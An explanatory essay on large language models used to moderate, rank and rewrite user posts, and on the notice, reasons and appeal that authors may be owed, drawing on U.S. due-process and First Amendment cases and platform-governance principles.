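# Notice, explanation and appeal when language models edit or rank human content

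## How language models judge human content and what it means to contest them

Content moderation means finding material that breaks the law or a platform's own rules, and acting on it. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a primer from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (Wisniak, 2025), quotes the definition in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms. The definition includes measures that affect the "availability, visibility, and accessibility" of such material, so pushing a post down the feed for breaking a rule is moderation, as is deleting it.

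Platforms have long used software for parts of content moderation. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an essay for the digital rights group EFF, traces the practice back to spam filters, keyword blacklists and tools that match uploads against known illegal images. In 2017 Facebook announced that it was using artificial intelligence on extremist material. During the 2020 pandemic, platforms had fewer human moderators and more posts to deal with, so they expanded automation in what looked like an emergency measure and kept it afterwards.

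The newest of these tools is the large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to written instructions (the prompt). It becomes a *language model judge* when someone gives it a piece of content and written criteria, and it returns a verdict, score, ranking or reworded version. Wisniak notes that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had begun testing such models on its own rules by February 2024.

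### One post, from prompt to action

In an invented example, Mara posts this to a local group: "My landlord left my neighbour a voicemail: 'Pay up or I'll burn you out.' Don't rent from him." The platform's policy is: "Remove threats of violence. Allow posts that report or condemn a threat."

Running every post through a large model is slow and expensive. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe the usual solution in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Smaller, faster models handle most posts, and the language model handles ambiguous ones, such as sarcasm or complex harassment. Mara's post contains the words "burn you out", which is enough for it to be passed to the language model.

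Software then pastes the policy and the post into one prompt. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named this method in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from the music company Spotify. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model made for it, which takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion along with the reasoning. The developer decides what to do with the conclusion. Real policies can be much longer than Mara's two sentences. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's.

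The model may return only a verdict, such as "threat", but a platform often wants a number too. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gets one by having each model choose between option A, flag the content, and option B, leave it alone, then measuring the probability the model assigns to A relative to B. Some providers hide these probabilities, which leaves only a confidence rating from 1 to 10 that the model generates as text.

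A model's score leads to a decision only when someone sets a threshold for acting on it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this step as a rule: act if *p̂(x)* > τ. Here *x* is the information that the decision maker holds about the case, *p̂(x)* is the model's estimate of the probability that the case falls under the rule, and τ is the threshold. If Mara's post gets 0.83, it comes down when τ is 0.8 but stays up when τ is 0.9, though neither the post nor the model has changed. The paper's examples are loans and exam cheating, but the rule applies to posts too. Whoever sets τ decides how many innocent people the system may act against in order to catch the guilty, and Freiesleben and colleagues call that an ethical choice.

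All six general-purpose models in Hu's main test were overconfident, so a confidence score of 0.83 does not mean an 83 percent chance of being right. The scores are still of some use for sorting cases. When Hu set aside the half with the lowest confidence, as if for human review, the error rate fell on the half that stayed automated, by an amount that depended on the model.

What the platform does next takes one of three forms:

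- *Removal* takes the post down or blocks access to it.
- *Demotion* lowers it in a feed, such as X's, or in search results, so that fewer people see it. Mara's post still sits on her own profile, looking perfectly normal.
- *Rewriting* shows readers a version of her words that a model has changed: a new headline (Google has done this to news articles), a summary, a translation. A summary that runs "Alder Street tenant: 'I'll burn you out'" turns the person reporting a threat into the person making it.

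The steps above are a poor fit for rewriting. Mara may have broken no rule and crossed no threshold, because the model's output is itself what readers see.

Finally, the platform may or may not notify Mara. A *statement of reasons* is a message that sets out what the platform did, on what grounds and by what means, and how to challenge it.

### Scoring, comparing and ranking

So far the model has judged Mara's post alone against a policy. Researchers call this pointwise judging, and it suits decisions about whether to remove a post. To order a feed or search results, the model can also use pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two items, or listwise judging, where it orders a whole list at once.

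The three methods often disagree. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of an answer that scores 5 when judged alone, while its rival scores 4, but doesn't reliably win when the model compares the two directly. A model can also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The methods also differ in how many judgments they require. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that pairwise verdicts agree better with human ones, but because the preferences can be circular, a full sort may require comparing every pair. For 1,000 posts, that is 499,500 comparisons instead of 1,000 scores. The order in which the two items appear also affects the result, so careful engineers run each pair in both orders.

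How a model judges a post matters to its author. If the model scored Mara's post alone, the score depends on her words, the policy and the model. If it ranked her post in a list, her place also depends on what other people wrote that afternoon. She may rank low without having done anything wrong, and moving her post up means moving someone else's down.

### What changed from older classifiers

In older automated moderation, people follow written guidelines to label thousands of posts as acceptable or not, and engineers train a classifier to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI points out, such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable posts from the examples, so moving that boundary means collecting new labels and training again.

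A platform that uses a language model as a judge can change its policy by editing a sentence. If Mara's platform decides to allow quoted threats only from the person who received them, an employee can add that rule in the morning, and her post will break it by the afternoon. Platforms are moving toward this approach, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring abusive language, as a sign of the shift. Other designs fall partway between the two approaches. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) matches a new post with similar past cases and uses their labels as votes, so changing the policy means relabelling those cases.

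The other obvious advantage of a language model is that it can produce reasons. A classifier gives Mara's platform a category and a number. A language model can add a written explanation, such as that the post contains a threat of arson, which the platform can forward to her. However, the explanation may not identify what actually produced the verdict.

On the whole, language models seem to judge posts better than existing moderation systems, but they also wrongly flag more of them. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and ran several current models on them with the full policy in the prompt. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67 percent of the posts that broke the rules, while Bluesky's own mix of automated labels and human moderators caught 12 percent. But the annotators agreed with every flag from Bluesky and judged that 45 percent of the posts Gemini 3.5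 flagged broke no rules. These figures are rough because the sample held only about 27 violating posts. Still, a platform that switched from a system like Bluesky's to such a model would catch far more abuse and also give many more authors grounds to appeal a wrongly flagged post. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-following model.

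The choice of model itself affects error rates. Among the small open models that Hu tested, one flagged 85 percent of harmless items and another missed 54 percent of harmful ones.

The wording of a policy can also change a model's verdicts. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several styles and tested it on 2,115 real requests for music playlists that human moderators had labelled. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.9 and 79.0 percent, but produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same even when different people are misjudged.

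Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this more strictly, on judges of AI agents' behaviour rather than of human posts. They reworded a policy, had three people certify that the meaning was the same, and counted how many more verdicts flipped than when the same prompt was run again. At worst, the excess was 9.1 percent. In three of the four main models, the most harmful change was moving the exceptions to a different place in the text. This is a problem for Mara, because her whole case rests on an exception.

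This weakness may be fading. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model that Weng and colleagues added, showed no extra flips under such rewording, and Majumdar and colleagues found that 95 to 96 percent of a model's verdicts stayed the same when it received more or less of the policy. The remaining flips probably occur on borderline posts, which are the ones people appeal.

Missing context is harder to fix by changing models, because a model has only what the software puts in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues supplied only single posts, without the surrounding thread, and list this as a limitation of their study. If Mara's neighbour had replied "it's true, I have the recording", a model in that set-up would not have received the reply.

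Two good models can also disagree about the same text. When one model in that study labeled a post rude and another labeled it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions. In Mara's case, one model might cite the ban on threats and another the allowance for reporting them. Two of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements to judge which model had decided better, and they agreed with each other only weakly. Some posts may have no right answer for an appeal to find.

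Palla and colleagues observe that when a verdict is wrong, it is difficult to say whether the fault lies in the policy text, the model's interpretation of it or some interaction of the two. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) add, in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, that a platform's policy is one of several sets of instructions the model receives, and that the model developer's instructions take priority over it.

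### The five parts of contestability

Contestability is the practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, respond to it, and have it reconsidered and corrected. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) reviewed 65 submissions on Australia's AI Ethics Framework and found no consensus on what the term means, only agreement that contestability protects individuals and needs the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) favors a narrow definition, the ability to alter a decision already made.

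Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means accepting the decision and being told what to change, such as "Delete the quotation and post again." Mara wants to argue that the policy allows her post as it stands, and she can't do that if the platform only lets her edit it.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out five points at which a challenge can fail, the first being that a person does not know why a decision went against her. When a language model demotes or rewrites her content, the challenge can fail even earlier, because she may not know that a decision was made. The first of the five parts here therefore covers whether she knows about the decision.

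Before Mara can contest a decision, she has to find out that the platform acted. If it removes her content, she may notice that it is missing. Demotion is harder to notice because it looks the same as a day when few people respond. A bad translation is shown only to people who read another language, so she may never see it.

To understand the decision, Mara needs to know which rule the platform applied, to which words, and whether a model made it. In her case, she needs to know that the system treated the landlord's words as her own. The notice "Your post violates our guidelines" includes none of this. A precise reason can be just as useless. Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but has no way to check it.

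**Answering.** She needs a way to give her side and her evidence, here the voicemail, to whoever can change the outcome. A form with only a "disagree" button has no place for it. Many people never appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports a survey of 519 social media users by Sarah Myers West, in which 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply. In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues asked users to design something better, and the proposals included better communication and someone to represent them.

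**Reconsideration** requires a person or system with the power to change the decision to review it. Users usually seek this through an *internal appeal*, which asks the platform itself to reconsider. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, lists correcting errors as the first purpose of appeals. An appeal fails if the platform runs the same prompt through the same model and gets 0.83 again. It can also fail with a human reviewer who has ten seconds and sees the model's paragraph about arson first. Mara would then have to work out how the reviewer interpreted the model's advice, a complication that *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* identifies whenever a human makes the final decision.

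A successful appeal needs an effective remedy. If the platform takes nine days to restore Mara's post, a new tenant may already have signed the lease. The platform may also leave a strike on her account, which would count against her next time. Lost reach is hard to restore, and correcting a summary does not inform the people who already read the wrong one.

### Four views

People disagree about how much of this a platform owes Mara. Some hold that anyone who restricts another person's words owes that person notice, reasons and an appeal to a human. Defenders of editorial freedom hold that ranking and editing are the platform's own speech, and that Mara has no more right to a hearing than a writer whose article a newspaper trims and prints on an inside page. Others would rather inspect the whole system, including its policies, thresholds and error rates, because individual appeals reveal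 only the mistakes that someone noticed and had the patience to contest. The newest view is that models can handle most appeals, and that Mara would do better with a second model that has her evidence in its prompt than with a tired human reviewer.

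## The view that authors are owed notice, reasons and a human appeal

People who think the platform owes Mara notice, reasons and a human appeal take much of their argument from American law on government benefits. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Judges have therefore had to decide what procedure officials must follow before taking something away without a trial.

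### Two cases about benefits

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the most demanding answer in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to. The city had a procedure that would be generous by the standards of social platforms. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first had to discuss those doubts with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with reasons and had seven days to request a review by a higher official and send a written statement. The recipient could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

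The Court held that this was not enough. Before payments stop, the recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to present evidence in person and question adverse witnesses. The recipient may bring a lawyer. The decision maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and must give reasons and cite the evidence for them. The Court was mainly concerned about the harm a mistake could do, because a person wrongly cut off could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits".

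Even in 1970 the Court did not require a hearing before every official act. It decided how much procedure a person should get by weighing how "grievous" the loss would be against the government's interest in acting quickly. Officials could seize food unfit for human use and hold the hearing later. A platform that takes down a genuine arson threat at once and hears the author afterwards could defend itself in the same way. Justice Black, dissenting, complained that the ruling rested on what the majority found fair and humane, and that nobody could predict how the Court would decide the next case.

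Six years later the Court set out what goes into the balance. A man named Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 and lost them in 1972, after a state agency looked at his questionnaire and at reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Court that judges should generally consider three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
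- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that further safeguards would require.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so Powell expected a wrongful cut-off to do less damage than in the welfare case, though he admitted that a final decision took more than a year. The evidence was mostly medical reports, which officials can judge on paper. The agency had sent Eldridge its tentative conclusion with reasons, his representative could read the whole file, and he could answer in writing. If he later won his claim, he would get full back pay. Powell also warned that the cost of extra hearings might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

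Mara's case resembles both in part. For most people, losing a post is far less serious than losing the rent money, so the first factor favors a lighter procedure. But her dispute is about whether she was making a threat or reporting one, and perhaps about whether the voicemail exists. Those are closer to the credibility questions that troubled the Court in the welfare case than to questions an X-ray could answer.

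Mara probably doesn't need an oral hearing. The Court required one in 1970 partly because many welfare recipients could not write effectively, but that reason is weaker when the dispute is over something the person wrote. Its other reason was that people who argue on paper can't adapt their case to what the decision maker thinks important. Giving them precise reasons for the decision largely solves that problem, as it did for Eldridge. If the platform tells Mara that it mistook the landlord's words for hers, she can answer in two sentences and attach the recording, but without that information she would have to guess what to address.

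Eldridge could receive back pay, but nobody can give Mara the readers she would have had last Tuesday, so in that respect she is worse off.

### Why apply a rule for governments to a company

None of this law binds a private platform. Powell wrote that procedural due process constrains "governmental decisions", so Mara has no constitutional claim against a company that deletes her post without a hearing. Supporters accept this but defend the view on other grounds.

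One argument for this view is based on the power of platforms. Fischman-Afori, in *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, observes that fair procedure in administrative law exists to protect individuals from the state, and argues that platforms which control the channels of public discussion should follow its main rules too: understandable reasons, objective review with human discretion, and a chance for the affected person to be heard. The obvious objection is that Mara can post somewhere else, while a welfare recipient has only one government to apply to. The strength of that objection depends on the case. Mara's warning is for people who might rent on Alder Street, and if they all read one local group, posting elsewhere is not much of an alternative.

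Wisniak argues instead from international human rights law, relying on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect rights and should run grievance mechanisms for people they harm. The principles do not legally bind companies. Binding duties require legislation, such as the European Union's DSA.

The third ground is the reasoning in *Mathews* itself. A wrong decision harms Mara equally whether an official or a company makes it, and in both cases someone can ask how often mistakes happen and how much it would cost to catch them. This seems the most persuasive of the three grounds, since it does not depend on treating Facebook as a state. It also guarantees the least, because the balance can go against the person asking for a hearing, as it did against Eldridge.

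### From government software to social platforms

The legal scholar Danielle Citron's article *Technological Due Process* (2008) applied due process to government software that cut off benefits or matched travellers against no-fly lists. Programmers who turn a policy into code can change the policy without anyone deciding to change it. In Colorado, programmers built hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

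Citron asked for audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each decision, so that notices can include them. She also wanted agencies to test their systems and open the source code to the public. She was wary of simply adding a human reviewer, because people tend to defer to computers, a habit called automation bias. She therefore proposed that agencies teach hearing officers that the systems make mistakes, and require the officers to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's output.

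An audit trail for Mara's post would record the exact prompt, the policy and model versions, the score and the threshold. It would show, for example, whether her neighbour's reply was in the prompt, but not why the model produced a score of 0.83.

Ten years after Citron's article, a group of rights organisations and academics applied similar ideas to private platforms in the Santa Clara Principles. The original version of 2018 was short and had three parts:

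- **Numbers.** Companies should publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend, broken down by the rule broken, the format, the source of the complaint and the location.
- **Notice.** A person whose post is removed should learn which post it was, which clause it broke, how the company detected it and how to appeal.
- **Appeal.** A person or panel with no part in the first decision should review the case, consider new information from the author, and report the result with enough reasoning for the author to understand it.

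The second version of the Santa Clara Principles, which followed a public consultation in 2020 and 2021, goes further. Under this version, companies should use automation to remove content only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the automated process. They should tell users when automated tools made or assisted a decision, and publish how often appeals succeed when software first flagged the post. Reviewers should know the language and cultural context of the post. Companies may skip notice in some cases, such as spam or malware, if their rules set out the exceptions.

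The revision also covers more kinds of action. It counts demoting a post for breaking a rule as enforcement, so Mara should be told about that too. The drafters considered including recommendation systems but judged this unworkable because such systems act so often and in such varied contexts. The revision therefore doesn't require notice when a post simply ranks low. It also doesn't require notice when a system badly summarizes a post that broke no rule, since the definition covers only action for non-compliance.

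Twelve large companies endorsed the principles, but by the time of the revision only Reddit had put them fully into practice, and the drafters found Facebook, YouTube and Twitter significantly lacking. Companies could endorse the principles without following them, which gives those who want a law a good argument.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that American law should give people a right to contest significant decisions by AI systems, including systems used by private companies. To show that this is practical, they pointed to disputes that companies already handle under federal law, such as challenges to credit card charges and copyright takedowns.

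Kaminski and Urban also separated two choices lawmakers face. A law can set exact steps and deadlines, or it can set a general standard and leave the procedure to the company. It can also give people a substantive right, or only a procedure. The second choice matters a good deal to Mara because if her appeal can rest only on the platform's own policy, the platform can lawfully respond by changing the policy.

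In copyright, a right to contest removals did not give platforms a reason to get the first decision right, which weakens the precedent. Fischman-Afori describes how platforms have removed material indiscriminately because they risk liability if they refuse a takedown request and gain little from examining it.

More recent proposals deal directly with language models. Wisniak asks lawmakers to require human oversight of moderation by these models and accessible appeals against their decisions. Wisniak would also require platforms to tell users when a model has acted on their content, disclose accuracy rates and how appeals are enforced, and assess the effects on human rights before and during use. Platforms should also keep enough human moderators to cope if a model fails. Models can sort simple cases or offer a second opinion, but people should make the final decisions.

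Wisniak would let a model triage appeals but not decide them, since an automated appeal against an automated decision could become a self-perpetuating loop. Wisniak told Hendrix (2025), in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, that when a platform rents its model from another company, it is unclear whom a user should appeal to. The simplest answer is that Mara should deal only with the platform, which chose the model and acted on its output. The platform can then take up the fault with its supplier.

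In the same 2025 interview, Wisniak called removal by language models too risky and ineffective for now, and saw more promise in using them to write personalised notices and help people appeal. The judgment on removal is now dated, because current models catch much more abuse than Bluesky's existing system did, but the same test had a high rate of wrong flags, so the case for appeals still holds.

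In July 2026 EFF published eight recommendations. Users should be able to appeal and supply context whenever they believe a human or a machine has wrongly removed their content, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. Automation should assist moderators without replacing them. Companies should disclose when and how they use it, audit it for bias, audit outside vendors to the same standard, and regularly publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights. The remaining two recommendations are that lawmakers should not mandate automated moderation, openly or in effect, and should not dictate technical and design choices to favor or disfavor particular expression.

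Supporters of the view differ over how much of it to put into law. Wisniak wants legislation to require human oversight. The coalition behind the Santa Clara Principles, which included EFF, said it had not designed them as a template for regulation. The worry is that a government with the power to dictate how platforms moderate could also use it against speech it dislikes.

The details are unsettled too. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, called for comments on how companies should handle transparency, appeals and escalation to human reviewers when language models enforce the rules.

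### When a review is worth its cost

The three factors in *Mathews* lend themselves to arithmetic, and the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* treats them as parameters. A simpler version is enough for posts. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *v* the chance that a review corrects a wrong decision, *L* the author's loss if the mistake stands, and *c* the cost of one review, in the same units as *L*. A review is worth its cost when

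*p* × *v* × *L* > *c*

In an invented example, *v* = 0.9, *L* = 10 and *c* = 2. If 5 percent of removals are wrong, reviewing a randomly chosen removal is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45, far less than *c*. If 30 percent are wrong, it is worth 2.7, which is more than *c*. Review is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 22 percent.

A platform can have good reason to review appeals even when it has no good reason to review every removal. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. Checking them all costs 2,000 and saves the authors 450. If 100 authors appeal and 30 of them are right, checking only those 100 posts costs 200 and saves the authors 270. By deciding whether to appeal, authors sort the cases at no cost to the platform, using knowledge about their posts that it doesn't have.

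Authors can judge whether to appeal only if they know that the platform acted and why. Without notice, many of the 30 would never appeal, and a vague reason would bring in more hopeless appeals and lower *p* again. An automated notice costs almost nothing to send, so the calculation supports notice for all 1,000 authors even though it supports human review for only 100. This arrangement does not help the 20 wronged authors who did not appeal.

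The value of *p* can depend heavily on which decisions one counts. In the disability system that Powell examined, reviewers reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions that claimants appealed beyond the first reconsideration, but only 12.2 percent of all decisions to deny benefits. Powell gave such rates limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had misjudged the file.

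The answer also depends on the stakes. If a wrongly suspended account costs a small trader 100 instead of 10, reviewing every suspension pays even at a 5 percent error rate, since 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5. The Santa Clara Principles similarly prioritize appeals against the most severe restrictions, such as removal and suspension.

A high error rate can have the same effect. According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, the company's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. If that means 77 of every 100 such deletions were wrong, reviewing each one would be worth 6.93 on the numbers above, and a person should have checked every deletion before it took effect. Those tools were older classifiers, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. But a platform-wide average error rate can hide a language or topic where the machine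 is mostly wrong.

Reviewers also make mistakes, sometimes putting real threats back online. Suppose a reviewer wrongly restores 5 percent of the posts that deserved removal, and each restored post does 10 units of harm. With *p* = 0.3, that reduces the value of each review by 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.35, leaving 2.35 against a cost of 2. At 10 percent, the gain disappears.

The calculation does not require the reviewer to be human. If a second model could review a post for 0.2 and correct mistakes just as often, it would be worth running on every removal, even at a 5 percent error rate. A supporter of human appeals has to argue either that the second model would correct mistakes less often, because it may miss the same mistakes as the first, or that a human decision has some value besides accuracy. Fischman-Afori makes the second kind of argument, that when a system cannot meaningfully explain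 its own output, the author should be able to ask for a fresh decision from a body that can. Language models now produce readable explanations, so this argument depends on whether those explanations are true.

### What the sum leaves out

*L* covers one author and one post, but an appeal can expose a fault that affects many others. If Mara's case reveals that someone moved the exception for reported threats to a part of the prompt where the model tends to miss it, fixing the prompt helps everyone who later reports a threat. Citron made this point about the *Mathews* balance, arguing that examining a computer system in one case may look too expensive until one counts the later cases the same system will decide. Others benefit only if the platform passes what it learns from appeals to the people who write the policy and the prompt.

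The sum also counts fifty wrong removals the same whether they are scattered at random or all fall on speakers of one dialect. A system that waits for appeals can make this unevenness worse. The Court in *Goldberg* quoted an observation that appealing takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have". A freelance journalist will probably appeal, but a tenant who writes in her third language and fears her landlord may not. If she doesn't, the removal will look correct in the platform's figures.

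Another argument for notice, reasons and appeal is dignity. Mara may want an answer even if the platform turns out to be right, because being told why and being able to reply are part of being treated as someone whose words matter. The arithmetic gives this no value, since it treats a review that changes nothing as only an expense. But concern for dignity doesn't determine how much a platform should spend. It strongly supports giving honest reasons and a real chance to reply, but it gives weaker support for a human reviewer if that person barely reads the case.

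Finally, readers lose information too. People who might have rented from Mara's landlord never learn what they missed, and they cannot appeal. EFF cites a 2025 joint declaration in which UN and regional representatives on free expression warned that AI moderation can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship. McSherry (2026), in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, accepts that perfect moderation at scale is impossible, but argues that powerful platforms must still try to come reasonably close, especially when access to good information affects political participation. The Santa Clara Principles suggest faster appeals for political posts during an election period, when even a successful appeal can come too late to inform voters.

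## The view that ranking and editing are the platform's own speech

Defenders of editorial freedom compare a platform to a newspaper rather than a benefits office. An editor who rejects a letter owes the writer no reasons or hearing, because choosing what to print is a form of speech. On this view, Mara's platform is also speaking when it removes her post or puts it at the bottom of the feed.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech. Mara had no due process claim against the company because it is private, and the First Amendment may also protect the company from laws meant to help her.

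### From newspapers to feeds

In the leading case, decided in 1974, Florida had required newspapers that criticised a political candidate to print the candidate's reply. The Supreme Court held that this took over the editor's job of deciding what goes in the paper. In 1995 the Court held that the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade could refuse to include a gay and lesbian group whose message they disliked, even though they had let in almost everyone else.

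The protection covers only those who are expressing something. A shopping mall had to let people hand out leaflets, and law schools had to let in military recruiters, because they were not speaking when they provided the space.

The Supreme Court applied these cases to social media in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms remove and rank posts. The Texas law, HB 20, barred platforms from disfavoring posts because of their viewpoint, and the governor who signed it accused the companies of silencing conservatives. NetChoice and CCIA, two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued to block both laws.

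Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, treated Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage like the newspaper and the parade. In her view, the companies write standards for what to exclude or push down, and by applying them they turn other people's posts into a "distinctive expressive offering". This holds even though they accept nearly everything and nobody thinks Facebook agrees with each post. A state may not change the mix to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

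This reasoning covers both the removal and the demotion of Mara's post, if the platform acted under its own standards. However, the Court did not strike down either law. The associations had challenged the laws as a whole, so the lower courts should have compared the unconstitutional applications with the constitutional ones across every service the laws might reach. The Court sent both cases back because they had not done so. Justice Alito wrote that the only binding holding was that NetChoice had yet to prove its case. Still, five justices signed Kagan's opinion in full, so lower courts will probably follow its account of feeds.

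### When nobody chose the message

In a footnote, the majority said it did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any content standard. McBrien's (2024) analysis for the privacy group EPIC, *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, concludes that the Court would protect only curation that enforces a platform's guidelines, and that platforms would have to justify any broader claim to protection.

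The platform has a strong claim to protection if Mara's post ranked low because the rule on threats counted against it, but it is an open question whether the ranking is protected if the reason was that her neighbours rarely click on posts about landlords. That second kind of ranking may be most of what a feed does, since Kagan wrote that platforms usually rank by a user's interests and past activity.

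Justice Barrett joined the Supreme Court majority but wrote separately, partly about AI. If people decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. But suppose the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask a large language model to determine what is "hateful" and remove it. Barrett asked, without answering, whether any human being with First Amendment rights has then chosen to exclude a message. She also noted that foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a platform's ownership could matter too.

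Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, asked whether a model's decision is as expressive as an editor's when even the model's programmers cannot explain it. If nobody knows why the model removed Mara's post, it is hard to call the removal a statement of anyone's views, but the platform will also find it hard to give her a true reason.

In their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed after the Texas case was remanded, NetChoice and CCIA respond on the platforms' behalf that people create all the moderation policies at the eight services named and write the algorithms that implement them. This argument is fairly convincing when the policy is detailed, because a model applying Meta's 26,000 words of policy has much less to decide than one applying the single word "hateful". People also choose the model and set the threshold for acting on its score.

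A newspaper owner delegates too, and the editors' choices still count as the newspaper's speech. Even if the owner tells an editor only to print good poetry, a human being makes the expressive choice, because the editor applies her own tastes. When a platform gives a model an equally vague instruction, no human makes that choice after the instruction is given.

Even with a detailed policy, the platform would have trouble calling Mara's removal its own speech. Its staff had decided to allow posts that report threats, and nobody there chose to exclude hers, but the model removed it anyway. Other verdicts depend on small differences in style and punctuation, as in the Spotify experiment, and those differences express no view about a post's subject.

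A platform's claim to be exercising editorial judgment is stronger for its policy than for any single decision made under it. The 1974 law made editors print what they wanted to leave out, but a user who appeals under the platform's own policy is asking the platform to follow the rules it chose.

Defenders of editorial freedom can reasonably reply that the right to edit includes the right to edit badly. In 1974 the Court protected editorial treatment "whether fair or unfair", and a newspaper that ignores its own style guide keeps its editorial freedom. A judge who could decide whether a platform had followed its own policy would also decide what the policy means. This is a strong argument against letting a court rule on Mara's post, but a weaker one against making the platform reconsider, because the platform would still make the final decision.

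The newspaper comparison applies differently to rewriting than to ranking. When a model turns Mara's warning into a headline that identifies her as the arsonist, the platform is publishing its own words as well as arranging other people's. That may strengthen its claim that it is speaking, but it also makes the platform responsible for a false statement about her.

### What Florida and Texas require

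Florida's law, SB 7072, covers platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. When such a platform removes or alters a user's post, it must send the user an explanation within seven days, including a "thorough rationale" and an account of how it became aware of the post. The word "alters" might cover some rewriting by a model, though the Court did not consider that.

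HB 20 applies to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. When a platform removes a post, it must tell the user why and let the user appeal. The platform then has 14 days, not counting weekends, to check the post against its own acceptable use policy and report the result. The law does not require a human reviewer for any of these steps.

NetChoice and CCIA's *Brief Regarding Texas House Bill 20 (2021) Sections 2 and 7's Scope* (2025) points out that the notice and appeal duties apply only to removal, while the viewpoint rule also covers "de-boosting". If the platform demoted Mara's post, Texas would not require it to tell her.

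Two federal appeals courts reviewed these duties in 2022 and disagreed, though both applied the standard from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about advertising. Under that standard, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not unduly burden speech. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that having to explain millions of decisions a day was unduly burdensome and would probably discourage platforms from moderating. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, found no undue burden because the platforms only had to "scale up" a complaint process they already ran.

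The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement, since a "thorough rationale" is more than a reason. According to Midpage's *NetChoice, LLC v. Attorney General*, a summary of the Florida ruling, the Eleventh Circuit lifted the block on several lighter disclosure duties. But the court also objected to how many explanations platforms would have to give, and that objection would apply to the Texas law too.

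The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide, for each service, whether the required explanations "unduly burden expression", and told them to bear in mind that running a main feed is expression. In their new complaint, NetChoice and CCIA join the words "unduly burden expression" to the phrase "individualized-explanation provisions", as if the Court had found an undue burden.

The question is still open in Texas. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* reports that the Fifth Circuit returned the case to the trial court in November 2024. The trial judge must find out how the platforms' algorithms, automated tools and human reviewers work, and whether the explanations the law requires burden the platforms. CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* records that the associations added a narrower claim about particular services in January 2025 and filed their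 account of what the law covers in August.

Texas added to platforms' duties in 2025 by passing HB 3133, which requires them to describe their complaint system in plain language. That August, an injunction was still blocking the disputed parts of HB 20. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which last updated its docket in July 2026, lists the case as ongoing.

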